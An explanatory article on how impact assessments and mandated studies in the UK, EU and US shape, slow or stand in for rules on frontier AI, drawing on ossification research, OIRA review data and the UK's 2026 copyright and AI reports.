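# Regulatory impact assessments and mandated studies as substitutes for frontier AI rules

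## What are impact assessments and mandated studies, and where do they enter lawmaking?

An impact assessment is a government's written estimate of the effects of a proposed rule and its alternatives. Officials in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States prepare one before most of their large regulations; US agencies call theirs a regulatory impact analysis. The practice became established in the US federal government in 1981, when President Reagan ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and most rich democracies have since adopted some version of it. A mandated study is a report that a law or an executive order requires, whether or not anyone must act on its findings. It may address the same questions as an impact assessment, but it need not relate to any particular rule.

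Impact assessments and mandated studies now matter to the politics of artificial intelligence because governments are deciding what to require of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. There is little agreed evidence on how likely serious harm is, and politicians who disagree about what to require can usually agree to ask for more. Whether the resulting analysis improves AI rules, slows them or replaces them depends a good deal on who has to write it, who may object to it, and what happens to the rule if they do.

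### What an assessment contains

The documents follow much the same order in all three jurisdictions. Officials describe a problem and explain why markets or existing law will not solve it. They list options, one of which is to do nothing, and that option serves as the baseline for the rest. They then estimate the costs and benefits of each option, set out how uncertain the estimates are, and name the option they prefer. Cost-benefit analysis, a comparison of a rule's total gains and losses in money as far as possible, supplies the arithmetic. With yearly benefits B, yearly costs C and a discount rate r that shrinks the weight of later years, the figure at the end is

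net present value = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

An imaginary rule might require ten AI developers to pay for outside safety tests before releasing a model, at £3 million a year each. The cost is easy to estimate at £30 million a year, plus whatever customers lose if releases are delayed. The benefit is the harm the tests would prevent, but officials have no series of past disasters from which to estimate how often such harm would occur. They can describe the benefit in words, or use break-even analysis to calculate how much the rule would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. Either way, the summary sheet shows a firm figure for the cost but no firm estimate of the benefit, and opponents of the rule will quote the cost.

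### The United Kingdom

The UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023) sets out two stages of analysis. Once a department prefers regulation to other courses, it writes an options assessment, which compares possible solutions while the details are still open. It later writes a final impact assessment, which goes to Parliament with the bill or regulations. According to the UK government's *Sending an options assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee for scrutiny*, departments may skip the final assessment if the effect is smaller than £10 million in either direction. But the OECD's *United Kingdom* profile adds that rules made through primary legislation need a full assessment whatever their size. The imaginary testing rule would exceed the £10 million threshold.

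A scrutiny body, an office that reviews the quality of assessments, sits between the two stages. Britain's is the independent Regulatory Policy Committee, which comments on how well a department has supported its case with evidence, "not on the merits of the policy itself". It rates each assessment fit or not fit for purpose. The rating depends only on the rationale for acting, the range of options (including the treatment of small firms) and the justification for the preferred one, as the committee noted in an opinion on planning committees (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026). A department could therefore pass with a weak estimate of an AI rule's benefits if it had explained the problem and compared the alternatives properly.

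Those alternatives must include ways of not regulating. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025) tells departments to consider them fully and early, and treats too limited a list as grounds for failing an assessment. In AI policy the obvious options are voluntary commitments, guidance and further research, so officials can properly consider a study as an alternative to a rule without meaning to stall. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the Better Regulation Framework promotes competition to deliver affordable prices* (2026) says the Committee may also fail an assessment whose analysis of competition does not support the chosen option. Any licensing scheme for AI developers would invite that objection.

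A department can still go ahead with a rule after its assessment gets a failing grade. Stephen Gibson, writing as chair of the Regulatory Policy Committee in The House's *Reforming the Better Regulation Framework is an opportunity to work more closely*, called such ratings rare and proposed that a department that still meant to proceed should explain itself to a select committee of MPs. Departments also don't always wait for the grade. In *Too many Impact Assessments are submitted late* (2025), the Committee complained that some assessments reached it after the bill was already in Parliament. It responds by publishing a "statement of lateness", but conceded that late submissions had, if anything, increased since it began doing so. The Committee's *RPC statement* (2026) reports that the environment department submitted its assessment of new biodiversity regulations on 11 June and laid the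 regulations before Parliament on 13 July, before scrutiny was finished.

British ministers can evidently proceed with a measure before their analysts have finished assessing it, which is evidence against any claim that the procedure by itself prevents AI legislation from becoming law. But the statements of lateness cover only measures that reached Parliament. Ideas that a department drops after a discouraging first draft of the options assessment aren't listed anywhere.

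### The European Union

In the EU, only the European Commission can in principle propose legislation, and most of the analysis happens before it does so. In a 2016 agreement with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, the Commission committed to assessing initiatives with significant economic, environmental or social impacts. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission that includes members recruited from outside, reviews the draft assessment and gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations or a negative one. After a negative opinion, the department normally has to revise its work and resubmit it. After a second, only the Commission's political leaders can decide to go ahead with the proposal. The Board can therefore delay a proposal by months, which the British committee cannot do.

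Even so, the European Commission granted this power and can suspend it. The Commission describes its 2021 guidelines as internal staff instructions that outsiders cannot treat as legally binding. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), the Commission relied on that point when civil society groups complained that it had skipped assessments for proposals it called urgent. The Ombudsman found that this practice was maladministration.

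The Commission then changed the system through *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (European Commission, 2026), a communication of 28 April 2026 that took effect at once. The Board now gives its three-grade opinions only on major proposals. It issues recommendations on "targeted" initiatives, which leave the policy objectives of existing law largely unchanged and aim to make it work more efficiently. It also issues recommendations on urgent proposals with significant expected impacts, for which the Commission will prepare an assessment "where feasible". In the most pressing cases, a single commissioner may waive the usual standards, and the Commission must then publish an analytical document within three months of adopting the proposal. The listed signs of urgency include a "political context creating a need for urgent action". In October 2026, *By invitation only*, a report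 by Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) for the campaign group Transparency International EU, described the matching revision of the guidelines as still under way.

The Commission says that more proposals will now come with an assessment. Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that the Board has still lost influence, because the Commission decides which proposals count as targeted or urgent and the Board has no say. Both claims can be true, since there may well be more assessments but fewer occasions on which proposals are sent back because their assessments are bad. A new law on frontier AI models would count as major and face the full procedure, while the Commission could loosen existing duties under the lighter one if it could present the change as a matter of efficiency.

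Assessment largely ends once a proposal leaves the European Commission. Parliament and the Council can rewrite the proposal, and both have promised to assess their substantial amendments when they think it appropriate. The Commission reports that Parliament used to do this in some cases but has stopped, and that the Council has never done it. Parliament and the Council added the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models through such amendments, since the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include them.

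### The United States

In the United States, the executive branch conducts regulatory analysis after Congress passes a statute that gives an agency authority. When the agency drafts a rule, it follows President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993. The agency sends each significant draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office with about 90 days to review it, publishes the proposal for public comment, and sends the final version back for a second review. A rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more needs a full analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives. President Biden raised that threshold to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump revoked the change on his first day back in office in January 2025.

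The imaginary testing rule would cost about $40 million a year, which is below the threshold. OIRA could still review it, because the order also covers rules that raise novel legal or policy issues, but the agency would then have to provide only a general assessment of costs and benefits. Frontier AI rules bind few companies, and that alone may keep some of these rules from getting a full analysis.

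OIRA can return a rule to the agency, though it rarely needs to. Susan Dudley, a former head of the office, reported in 2022 that OIRA recorded fewer than 1 percent of rules as returned and about 6 percent as withdrawn by the agency during review. Most bargaining happens between staff and ends in changes to the text, so it is harder for outsiders to see that a rule has been weakened than that it has been vetoed.

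In January 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14192, which told agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal for every new one and to keep the net cost of new and repealed rules that fiscal year well below zero. The limit covers only costs, so an agency would still have to find offsetting repeals for an AI rule whose expected benefits far exceeded its costs, unless the rule fell under an exemption such as the one for national security functions. In February, Executive Order 14215 extended OIRA review to independent regulators, which had been largely exempt. These include the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, either of which could plausibly issue AI rules. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

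Circular A-4, a guidance document from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OIRA's parent, sets out the method. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, traces the analytical duty behind it to Clinton's order. OMB issued the circular in 2003 and published a revised draft in April 2023. Eight outside reviewers commented on the draft, including Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. OMB issued the final revision in November 2023, but little more than a year later Trump instructed it, in Executive Order 14192, to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

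The choice of version matters for risks that may lie decades ahead. Agencies following the reinstated 2003 text show results at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, whereas the 2023 revision had set a default of 2 percent. Preventing $1 billion of harm thirty years from now is worth about $552 million today at 2 percent, $412 million at 3 percent and $131 million at 7 percent. A safety rule whose benefits come late therefore looks weaker under the 2003 text, even if the estimated harm is the same.

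Courts provide the last check on an agency's analysis. Executive Order 12866 gives nobody a right to sue, but the analysis becomes part of the record that judges examine when a company challenges a rule as "arbitrary or capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholder nominations because the agency had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. That ruling gives agency lawyers reason to ask for longer analyses.

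These requirements apply only when an agency proposes a rule. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, Livermore (2022) considers this the main defect in how the American system handles extreme risks. OIRA has very little influence over what agencies put on their agendas, and judges do not ask whether an agency should have worked on a more valuable rule instead. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore restrain an overactive agency but can do almost nothing to make a passive one act. Livermore thinks catastrophic risk, including from advanced AI, is much more likely to come from government inaction than from government action, yet nobody has to analyse a decision not to act. He proposes that OIRA lead a standing review of such risks, modelled partly on the "prompt letters" it used under George W. Bush to press agencies to act.

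His point also applies to Europe. Every British and EU assessment includes "do nothing" as an option, but only after a department has proposed an alternative, so a government that never proposes a frontier AI rule never has to estimate the consequences of not having one.

### Measures that escape assessment, and studies without a rule

Much government action on AI goes through none of these procedures. A member of Congress can introduce an AI bill without any analysis. The Congressional Budget Office may later estimate the bill's effect on the federal budget and the cost of any mandates in it, but it does not weigh them against the bill's benefits to the public. State legislators usually see a fiscal note on what a bill would cost the state. Presidents can issue executive orders, or revoke an earlier president's, without a regulatory impact analysis. A formal impact assessment is therefore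 seldom the reason an AI bill dies in a legislature, and a search for the influence of analysis has to include the studies that legislators and presidents commission.

Mandated studies and impact assessments involve different incentives. A department that writes an impact assessment wants its rule, and finishing the document brings the rule closer. A body ordered to produce a mandated study fulfils its duty by publishing it. No scrutiny body has to check the work, and no minister or legislator has to decide anything afterwards unless the mandate requires it. In 2023, for example, President Biden ordered a report on AI models whose parameters anyone can download, when no agency had a draft rule on them. The British Parliament went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment of policy options on copyright and AI without an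 accompanying bill.

A study of this kind can still help a law pass by settling a disputed fact or by giving cautious legislators a way to defend voting for it, though they can also use the study to justify not voting.

### Four possible effects

Analysis can affect a rule in four ways. It can improve the rule, as when officials find a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety or notice a harm they had missed. It can delay the rule, and researchers have tried to measure by how much. It can lead to dilution, the weakening of a rule in response to an assessment, for instance through a narrower scope or lighter duties. Or it can lead to substitution, where the assessment or study takes the place of a rule that the government would otherwise have made.

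These effects overlap. Delay can become substitution, since a rule postponed for long enough may lose its sponsor. People who disagree about whether small developers are dangerous may also disagree about whether exempting them dilutes a rule or improves it. Calling a change dilution therefore requires some evidence about the protection lost, as well as a comparison of drafts.

The most serious charge is that a study was substituted for a rule, and people make it loosely. The record should show three things to support it. First, there was a live proposal, such as a bill, a draft regulation or a firm government commitment, whose backers had some prospect of getting it adopted. Second, somebody replaced the proposal with a study, as when a committee strikes out a testing duty and inserts an order to report on testing within a year. Third, enough time has passed since the study was published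 for a rule it could have supported to be adopted, and none has been.

Even a case that meets all three conditions may mislead. If the bill never had the votes, its sponsors may have accepted the study as a consolation, in which case the study did not displace a rule. If an election or an industry campaign defeated the proposal, the report only coincided with the defeat. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from the time of the exchange: vote counts, successive drafts, and what the sponsors and opponents said they were trading. A study that finds good reasons against a rule and persuades legislators of them is harder to classify, because no rule follows but the study has served its purpose of informing the decision.

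## Does impact analysis slow rules down or weaken them?

American legal scholars have complained since the early 1990s that federal rulemaking has ossified, meaning that accumulated procedural and analytical duties have made it slow and rare. Law professor Thomas McGarity made the classic statement of this claim in a 1992 article. He wrote that agencies leave problems unregulated, take longer to write rules, abandon proposals halfway, and turn to guidance and other informal devices that avoid the rulemaking procedure. He mainly blamed judges, who had begun to demand long written justifications, but also blamed White House review. Impact analysis is therefore one of several burdens, and most of the evidence measures their combined effect.

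### Forty years of rules at the Interior Department

Much of the early evidence came from case studies of rules that had gone badly. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee instead collected every rule that the US Department of the Interior put out for public comment between 1950 and 1990, and matched each proposal to its final version. They chose Interior because its main bureaus existed throughout the period and dealt with everything from endangered species and grazing to mining and free speech in national parks. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules, some of which came from the same proposal. Since the literature dates ossification to the mid-1970s, they compared the years up to 1975 with the years after.

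Interior's average yearly output of proposals and final rules rose by more than half, although the bureaus differed. The Fish and Wildlife Service raised its output by over 170 percent, largely because Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs issued 28 percent fewer proposals. Officials completed about the same share of proposals in both periods, 89 percent in the early one and 88 percent in the later one. On McGarity's fourth symptom, the Yackees cite Connor Raso, who found that five other agencies issued on average only about eight significant guidance documents for every hundred rules between 1996 and 2006.

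Rules did take longer, however. Before 1976 Interior finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and about 90 percent within a year. Afterwards it finished about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90 percent. Only 17 rules in the whole dataset took five years or more.

Some of the extra time evidently went into explanation. The National Park Service's average proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and its average final rule from 849 to 4,014. In 1959 the Service could address public comments in a single sentence without saying whether it had received any. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House. Whether the extra time was a harmful delay depends on how much one values the explanation.

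The Interior figures are weak evidence of the effect of impact analysis in particular. President Reagan issued his order on cost-benefit analysis in 1981, some years into the later period, and by then judges had already become more demanding and Congress had passed new statutes. Also, probably few of Interior's rules were large enough to need a full analysis.

An earlier study by the same researchers, covering 14,495 rules that federal agencies began between 1988 and 2006, comes closer to isolating the effect of White House review. Cary Coglianese, who reviewed the study for the online law journal Jotwell in 2012, reported that rules subject to OMB review were completed sooner than others, after allowing for factors such as deadlines and departmental budgets. Review was associated with further delay only among the minority of rules still unfinished after about 21 months. The Yackees suspected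 that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House will see. If so, review itself may not have sped up the rules, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that review routinely stalls ordinary rules. It also suggests that review may further delay rules that political controversy has already slowed.

### Rules with high stakes

Pierce (2012) replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the Yackees' Interior study had tested the wrong claim. Pierce, an administrative lawyer at George Washington University, conceded that he and others had described ossification too broadly. They had meant only controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly the hundred or so that the White House classes as economically significant, and not the thousands of routine rules that agencies issue each year. A frontier AI rule would probably be controversial enough to belong in this group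 even if its direct costs were modest.

Pierce also objected that the Yackees counted time only from a rule's proposal. Judges reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow, so an agency has to do most of its work before it publishes the proposal. He cited a study by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air emissions, which took an average of four years before proposal and one and a half years after. If the same ratio held at Interior, Pierce argued, a rule that seemed to take two years would have taken six to eight. This extrapolation is doubtful, because standards for toxic emissions are highly technical and nothing shows that a rule on grazing permits needs as much preparation. But Pierce was right that the Yackees' measure left out the work done before proposal, as they had acknowledged themselves.

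Pierce admitted that his own side lacked good numbers. Studies of high-stakes rules had mostly looked at one or a few cases each, and he called for someone to time a large sample. A later article in *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, partly met that need. It timed 361 major rules that agencies issued between 2005 and 2014, from each rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's published list of rules in preparation, to final publication. The median was 401 days. Agencies finished 46 percent of the rules in under a year, while 34 rules took between five and ten years and six took more than ten.

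The time needed to issue a rule varied widely by agency. The agency that runs Medicare typically took just over a year, and the EPA's air office took two and a half. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose rules industry almost always resists, issued only four major rules in the period, and they took a decade on average. Rules could move much faster when they were a political priority. The Obama administration completed 61 major rules under the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance within about two years of the laws' passage.

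The Cato study concludes that agencies face too few barriers. Its data do not settle that, and they may understate how long some rules take, because officials can work on a rule before listing it. The sample also includes 22 rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal or listing, although leaving them out raises the median only to 440 days. The data do show that rules subject to the same formal requirements can take one year or ten, so most of the difference must come from the agency's resources, the strength of the opposition, the risk of litigation and how much the president wants the rule. A frontier AI rule might meet as much resistance as the workplace safety rules did, or have as much political backing as the financial rules had.

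### Time spent at OIRA

Review by OIRA is easier to time, because the government publishes the dates. Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, reported that reviews took an average of 56 days in 2006. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, which draws on the same official database, puts the usual time at roughly two and a half months. The institute, which campaigns against regulation, counted 449 rules under review in 2025, 98 of them economically significant. It noted that reviews took less time between 1991 and 1993, although OIRA handled many more rules then.

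The advocacy group Public Citizen reported much more negative findings in 2012. It calculated that 51 percent of the rules submitted to OIRA had exceeded 120 days, the 90-day limit plus a 30-day extension (Gaffney 2012, *Report Highlights Negative Effects of Regulations on Regulatory Agencies*). Six of eight significant rules from the Food and Drug Administration had run over. One, which required identification codes on medical devices, had been with OIRA since July 2011. Public Citizen also found that agencies missed nearly four-fifths of the deadlines Congress had set for rules.

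An overrun rate of 51 percent seems inconsistent with average review times of two or three months. The figures cover different years, which may explain part of the gap, but the choice of rules may explain more. A count of the rules waiting at OIRA on a given day picks up many slow ones, because they stay in the queue longer, whereas an average over all completed reviews includes the many that pass quickly. Both figures also measure time only from when the agency formally submits its draft, so they exclude the months it may have spent preparing an analysis it expected OIRA to accept.

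If Wagner's EPA rules are representative, a difficult rule takes over five years from start to finish, and a typical OIRA review would account for a few months of that. A review that lasts a year or more can still matter a great deal if an election takes place during it.

### Rules that leave no record

These figures cover only rules that agencies proposed or completed. They omit rules that officials gave up on after a discouraging first estimate, or never drafted because they foresaw years of analysis. This omission is the main obstacle to measuring ossification, and it affects even the most reassuring results. Interior's steady 88 percent completion rate could mean that the procedure did little harm, or equally that officials had learned to propose only what they knew they could finish. The Yackees acknowledged that they could not tell these explanations apart.

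The Cato data have the same gap. A rule enters the sample only when an agency publishes it, so one that has sat in the Unified Agenda for twelve years without result does not lengthen the average. The workplace safety agency tried for years to regulate repetitive strain and other ergonomic injuries, and ultimately failed. That attempt is known because the fight over it became famous, but most abandoned ideas are not well known.

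It is also hard to decide how many rules there should have been. McGarity told the Yackees that he had argued only that agencies regulate less than they should, not that they regulate less than they once did. Rising output does little to refute that claim if the need for rules rose faster. The Yackees tried to check whether it had by tracking how often members of Congress mentioned each bureau and how favourably the public viewed government action. They found no sign that demand for rules had grown faster than supply, and the public mood was more conservative in the later period. But these measures are crude and would miss a technical hazard that few voters had heard of.

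Abandoned rules are occasionally documented. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked five agencies how President Trump's first-term limits on regulatory costs had affected their work. Three said they had not needed to postpone any rules, but the Coast Guard had set aside 13 projects that would otherwise have gone ahead, including rules on fishing vessels and offshore activities. When Congress relaxed the Consumer Product Safety Commission's duty to compare costs and benefits, the commission stopped making the comparison because it expected to issue rules faster without it. Officials there clearly thought the analysis caused delay, though government-wide averages may not show the same effect.

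### Whether analysis changes what rules contain

A rule can be published on time and still emerge weaker. The official statistics on OIRA reviews do not measure how often this happens, because they count a change the same way whether it cuts a duty, adds one or corrects a footnote. Of the 600 or so rules that OIRA reviewed in 2006, it accepted 27 percent unchanged and 69 percent with changes. Agencies withdrew the remaining 4 percent or had submitted them improperly.

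Hahn and Tetlock reviewed the research on whether economic analysis affects regulatory decisions. They found that it had probably mattered in particular cases but saw little compelling evidence of a large overall effect, and in their abstract they called the link between analysis and policy "tenuous". One of their own calculations supports this. From 1995 to 2005, US agencies issued 95 major rules for which they had put a money value on substantial costs and benefits, and 14 of those rules appeared to cost more than they were worth on the government's own figures. A 2006 Cato Institute article started from the same puzzle, that requirements for analysis had neither stopped rulemaking nor made rules more efficient.

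In the best-known case where analysis influenced a rule, the rule became stricter. When the Reagan administration took office in 1981, it planned to scrap a rule that was phasing lead out of petrol. The first analysis showed benefits so far above costs that officials quickly organised a more detailed one. They estimated the cost to refiners at under $2 billion and the largest benefit, lower blood pressure in adults, at over $18 billion. That benefit had played little part in the political argument. The administration adopted a much stricter limit and saved refiners an estimated $200 million by letting them bank credits for early reductions. But lead was unusually well suited to this kind of analysis because scientists could measure it in blood and estimate the damage per unit. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a catastrophe involving frontier AI.

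Many analyses are too thin to change anyone's mind. Hahn and Tetlock cite a review of 74 EPA analyses, of which 69 percent gave no quantitative information on net benefits. Andrea Renda checked all 70 major impact assessments that the European Commission had completed by June 2005. He found that 19 percent gave a best estimate of total costs and 13 percent gave one of total benefits. His figures predate the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, so they describe only the early years of the European system.

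The most systematic American evidence comes from the Regulatory Report Card, a project of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, which favours markets over regulation. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig, 2016) summarises the project's results for 130 economically significant rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013, excluding those that merely implemented federal spending or tax programmes. Two trained evaluators scored each proposal and its analysis against criteria from government guidance. The average quality score was 10.7 out of 20. Only 25 analyses considered a wide range of alternatives, and only 17 offered reasonably thorough evidence that the agency had correctly identified the cause of the problem.

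The Report Card also evaluated whether agencies explained how the analysis affected their decisions. They gave no explanation for 59 percent of the rules and a reasonably thorough one for 22 percent. The scores are based on what agencies wrote, which may differ from what they did. An agency might claim an influence that never existed, but Ellig thought it at least as plausible that an agency would fail to mention a real one, because openly relying on an analysis invites a court to examine it.

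In his Senate testimony, *Comprehensive Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Ellig (2015) added that analyses often looked like advocacy for decisions agencies had already made. He also observed that administrations of both parties had accepted weaker analysis for the rules they cared about most, such as homeland security rules under George W. Bush and health insurance rules under Barack Obama. In his view, this happened because OIRA works for the president, and its head can credibly threaten to block a rule only when he expects to win the political argument inside the administration. Ellig saw this as a failing and wanted stricter requirements, but it is also evidence that analysis need not stop a rule that a president is determined to issue.

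Analysis may carry weight in court that it does not carry at OIRA. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, by Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, examined 126 of these rules that agencies later finalised. Judges had struck down at least part of 23 of them, or 18 percent. When the agency had not explained how it used the analysis, the quality of that analysis made no detectable difference. When the agency had explained, each additional point of quality on the 20-point scale was associated with a 3.7 percentage-point fall in the risk of losing. An explanation raised the risk only when the analysis was very poor, with a score of five or below.

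The estimate is fragile because it rests on only 23 losses and uses some twenty control variables, and the sample excludes every rule that an agency dropped before the final stage. If the pattern is real, though, an agency with a bad analysis has a perverse incentive to publish it and say nothing about using it, which would help explain the silence that Ellig found. Relying on a good analysis would protect the agency, so the months spent on analysis may save time in litigation later.

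Judges appear to use economic analysis both for and against regulation. Carrigan and colleagues cite a review of appellate cases in which courts rejected 57 percent of the challenges to an agency's economic analysis. When judges did strike something down, slightly more of the decisions implied that the agency had regulated too little than too much.

### British assessments that arrive after the decision

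The British evidence mostly concerns timing. In 2022 the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which examines regulations that ministers make under existing Acts, criticised late assessments in its report *Losing Impact*. In the subtitle, it wrote that the assessment system "is failing Parliament and the public". The Regulatory Policy Committee responded by promising to publish its statements of lateness. By February 2025 the Department for Business and Trade, which sponsors the Regulatory Policy Committee, had the most late assessments, with four.

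Late submissions to the Committee continued after the government changed at the 2024 election. Several of the newer ones involved bills that ministers had brought forward under an urgent procedure. The Committee accepted that ministers might want to move fast on a manifesto commitment. This resembles Ellig's finding in Washington that governments demand the least analysis for the measures they most want.

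If officials write an assessment after ministers have decided on a bill, it can neither have blocked the bill nor improved the decision. Late submission to the Committee is weaker evidence, since the department may have done the work earlier, but it does show that independent scrutiny did not hold those measures up. A bill with only lukewarm cabinet support might still have waited indefinitely for its assessment, and it would never appear in the Committee's lists.

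### Whether cost-benefit analysis could stop a US rule on frontier AI

Suppose a US agency proposed the imaginary testing rule on a scale large enough to need a full analysis. Several groups could use the analysis against the rule, beginning with the agency's own staff, though they seem unlikely to do so if they want the rule. Agency economists often start work after their colleagues have settled the main terms, and their analysis may contain few numbers. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37, or 22 percent, quantified at least some costs and some benefits. An analysis that weak can hardly show that a rule fails a cost-benefit test. Agencies differ, however, and one with many economists and a strong tradition of analysis might drop an AI rule because of its own analysis before anyone outside heard of it. There is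 no good evidence on how likely that is.

Opponents elsewhere in government could attack the estimates in an impact analysis at any stage. OIRA circulates drafts and collects objections from other departments and White House advisers, some of whom would worry about slowing American companies. AI developers could hire their own economists to dispute the estimates. Researchers have studied such challenges less than the other ways impact analysis can affect a rule, and nobody can sensibly say how likely they are.

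OIRA rarely blocks rules outright. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during review, but some of these failed for political reasons or were later resubmitted. Bridget Dooling, drawing on her own experience of regulatory review, points out that the office has only about 50 staff and that presidential advisers who want a rule overrule the office. Still, its behaviour depends on who runs it. John Graham, its head under George W. Bush, sent back 14 rules in 2001 with public letters criticising them, then four in 2002 and no more than two in any later year.

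OIRA is more likely to weaken a rule than to veto it. Its staff can press for a looser standard when a detailed analysis shows that the last increment of strictness would add more costs than benefits, which happens most often with narrow technical rules. They would have much more that is specific to argue about in a frontier AI rule that set a numerical threshold for the models it covered than in one that imposed a general duty to manage serious risks.

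Almost every major rule is eventually challenged in court. Agencies typically win about 70 percent of these cases, although by one measure the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90 percent by July 2019. Both figures include defeats on any ground. Practising administrative lawyers have the impression, not based on a count, that most cases are decided on procedure or legal authority and few on the substance of a cost-benefit analysis. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a financial reporting rule whose benefits the agency had described only in words, observing that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA, has argued that even a $600 million rule against an unquantifiable risk of financial crisis should survive. An agency trying to prevent an AI catastrophe could use the same argument, but in 2011 the Washington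 court struck down the rule on shareholder nominations for inadequate economic analysis.

On this evidence, cost-benefit analysis alone would probably not stop a frontier AI rule that a president wanted. This conclusion is tentative because several steps in the argument depend on the views of a few officials and lawyers, on questions where other specialists disagree. The least certain step concerns what happens inside the agency, which is also the hardest part to observe. The conclusion also fits the Biden years best, when OIRA's leaders were broadly sympathetic to regulation.

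In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The "arbitrary or capricious" test is formally separate and remains in place, but Carrigan and colleagues think *Loper Bright* could lead judges to examine agencies' analyses more closely, especially in combination with *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). In that case, the justices on both sides agreed that agencies should normally consider costs when the statute allows it.

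For frontier AI rules, the greater danger is probably that a court will find the agency lacks authority to issue them. An agency relying on an older statute would have to persuade a judge that Congress had given it power over a technology that hardly existed when the law passed, and the judge would no longer have to defer to the agency's interpretation. If it failed, the rule would be struck down, however good its economic analysis. Congress could remove most of this risk by explicitly granting the agency that power.

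President Trump's second-term orders also subject independent regulators to OIRA review. These agencies had looked like an easier route for an AI rule because they were exempt. The added delay seems modest so far. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026) gives an average of 70 days for rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The more important effect is that the White House can now hold back rules from agencies that once answered mainly to their own commissioners.

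The order requiring ten repeals for each new rule, which doesn't take benefits into account, could also prove a bigger obstacle than the first-term cap. Judging by what agencies told the GAO, that cap had limited effects, but it required only two repeals per rule. The Coast Guard's 13 projects show who is harmed when the cap does constrain an agency.

The administration has made it easier to remove rules without analysis. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* describes an October 2025 memorandum in which Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of OIRA, encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of impact analyses. He also cut the maximum review time for deregulatory actions from 120 days to 28, and to 14 in some cases. The Center cautions that most of the administration's extensions of executive power face legal challenges. If this change survives,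 a future government could repeal a frontier AI rule with far less analysis than its predecessor needed to adopt it.

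## Has the UK studied AI instead of legislating on it?

In 2024 the British government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models and proposed changing copyright law to make it easier to train models on published works. By early December 2026 it had legislated on neither. Parliament ordered a study of the copyright question by statute, during a dispute over a specific rule. It ordered no such study on frontier AI, and the government does not appear to have published any assessment of the bill it promised.

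### A transparency duty becomes two reports

AI developers train their models on enormous amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Companies usually need the owners' permission to copy copyrighted works in Britain for training. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on four options and said it preferred a copyright exception for text and data mining (the bulk copying and analysis of works by computer). The exception would have let developers use works without a licence unless the owner had opted out. Musicians, authors and film-makers objected strongly.

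The Data (Use and Access) Bill, a wide-ranging measure on data protection and digital records, was going through Parliament at the time. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, tried to amend it to make developers disclose which copyright works they had copied. Her amendments were meant to help owners enforce their rights, since an owner who doesn't know that a company has copied a work can't sue or ask for a fee. They did not address the proposed exception.

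Ministers resisted and instead added clauses to the bill in May 2025 that required an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within twelve months. Peers thought this inadequate, and on 12 May they voted for a version of Kidron's amendment by 272 to 125. The Commons removed it two days later by 297 to 168, invoking its right to reject Lords amendments that would cost public money. The Lords tried again, the government cut the deadline to nine months, and in June the Lords conceded. The clauses became sections 135 and 136 of the Act.

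Section 135 required ministers to assess the economic impact of each of the four options on copyright owners, AI developers and AI users, including individuals and small firms. Section 136 required them to report on developers' access to data, transparency, technical controls, licensing and enforcement. Neither section required them to act on the findings.

### An assessment without estimates

The government published both documents on 18 March 2026, just as the nine months ran out. The economic assessment, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), assesses the four options from the consultation. Doing nothing would leave the need for permission in place. Option 1 would require a licence in every case, extend that requirement to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, and add transparency duties. Option 2 would create a broad exception with no opt-out.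 Option 3, the government's original plan, would create an exception with an opt-out and some transparency requirements.

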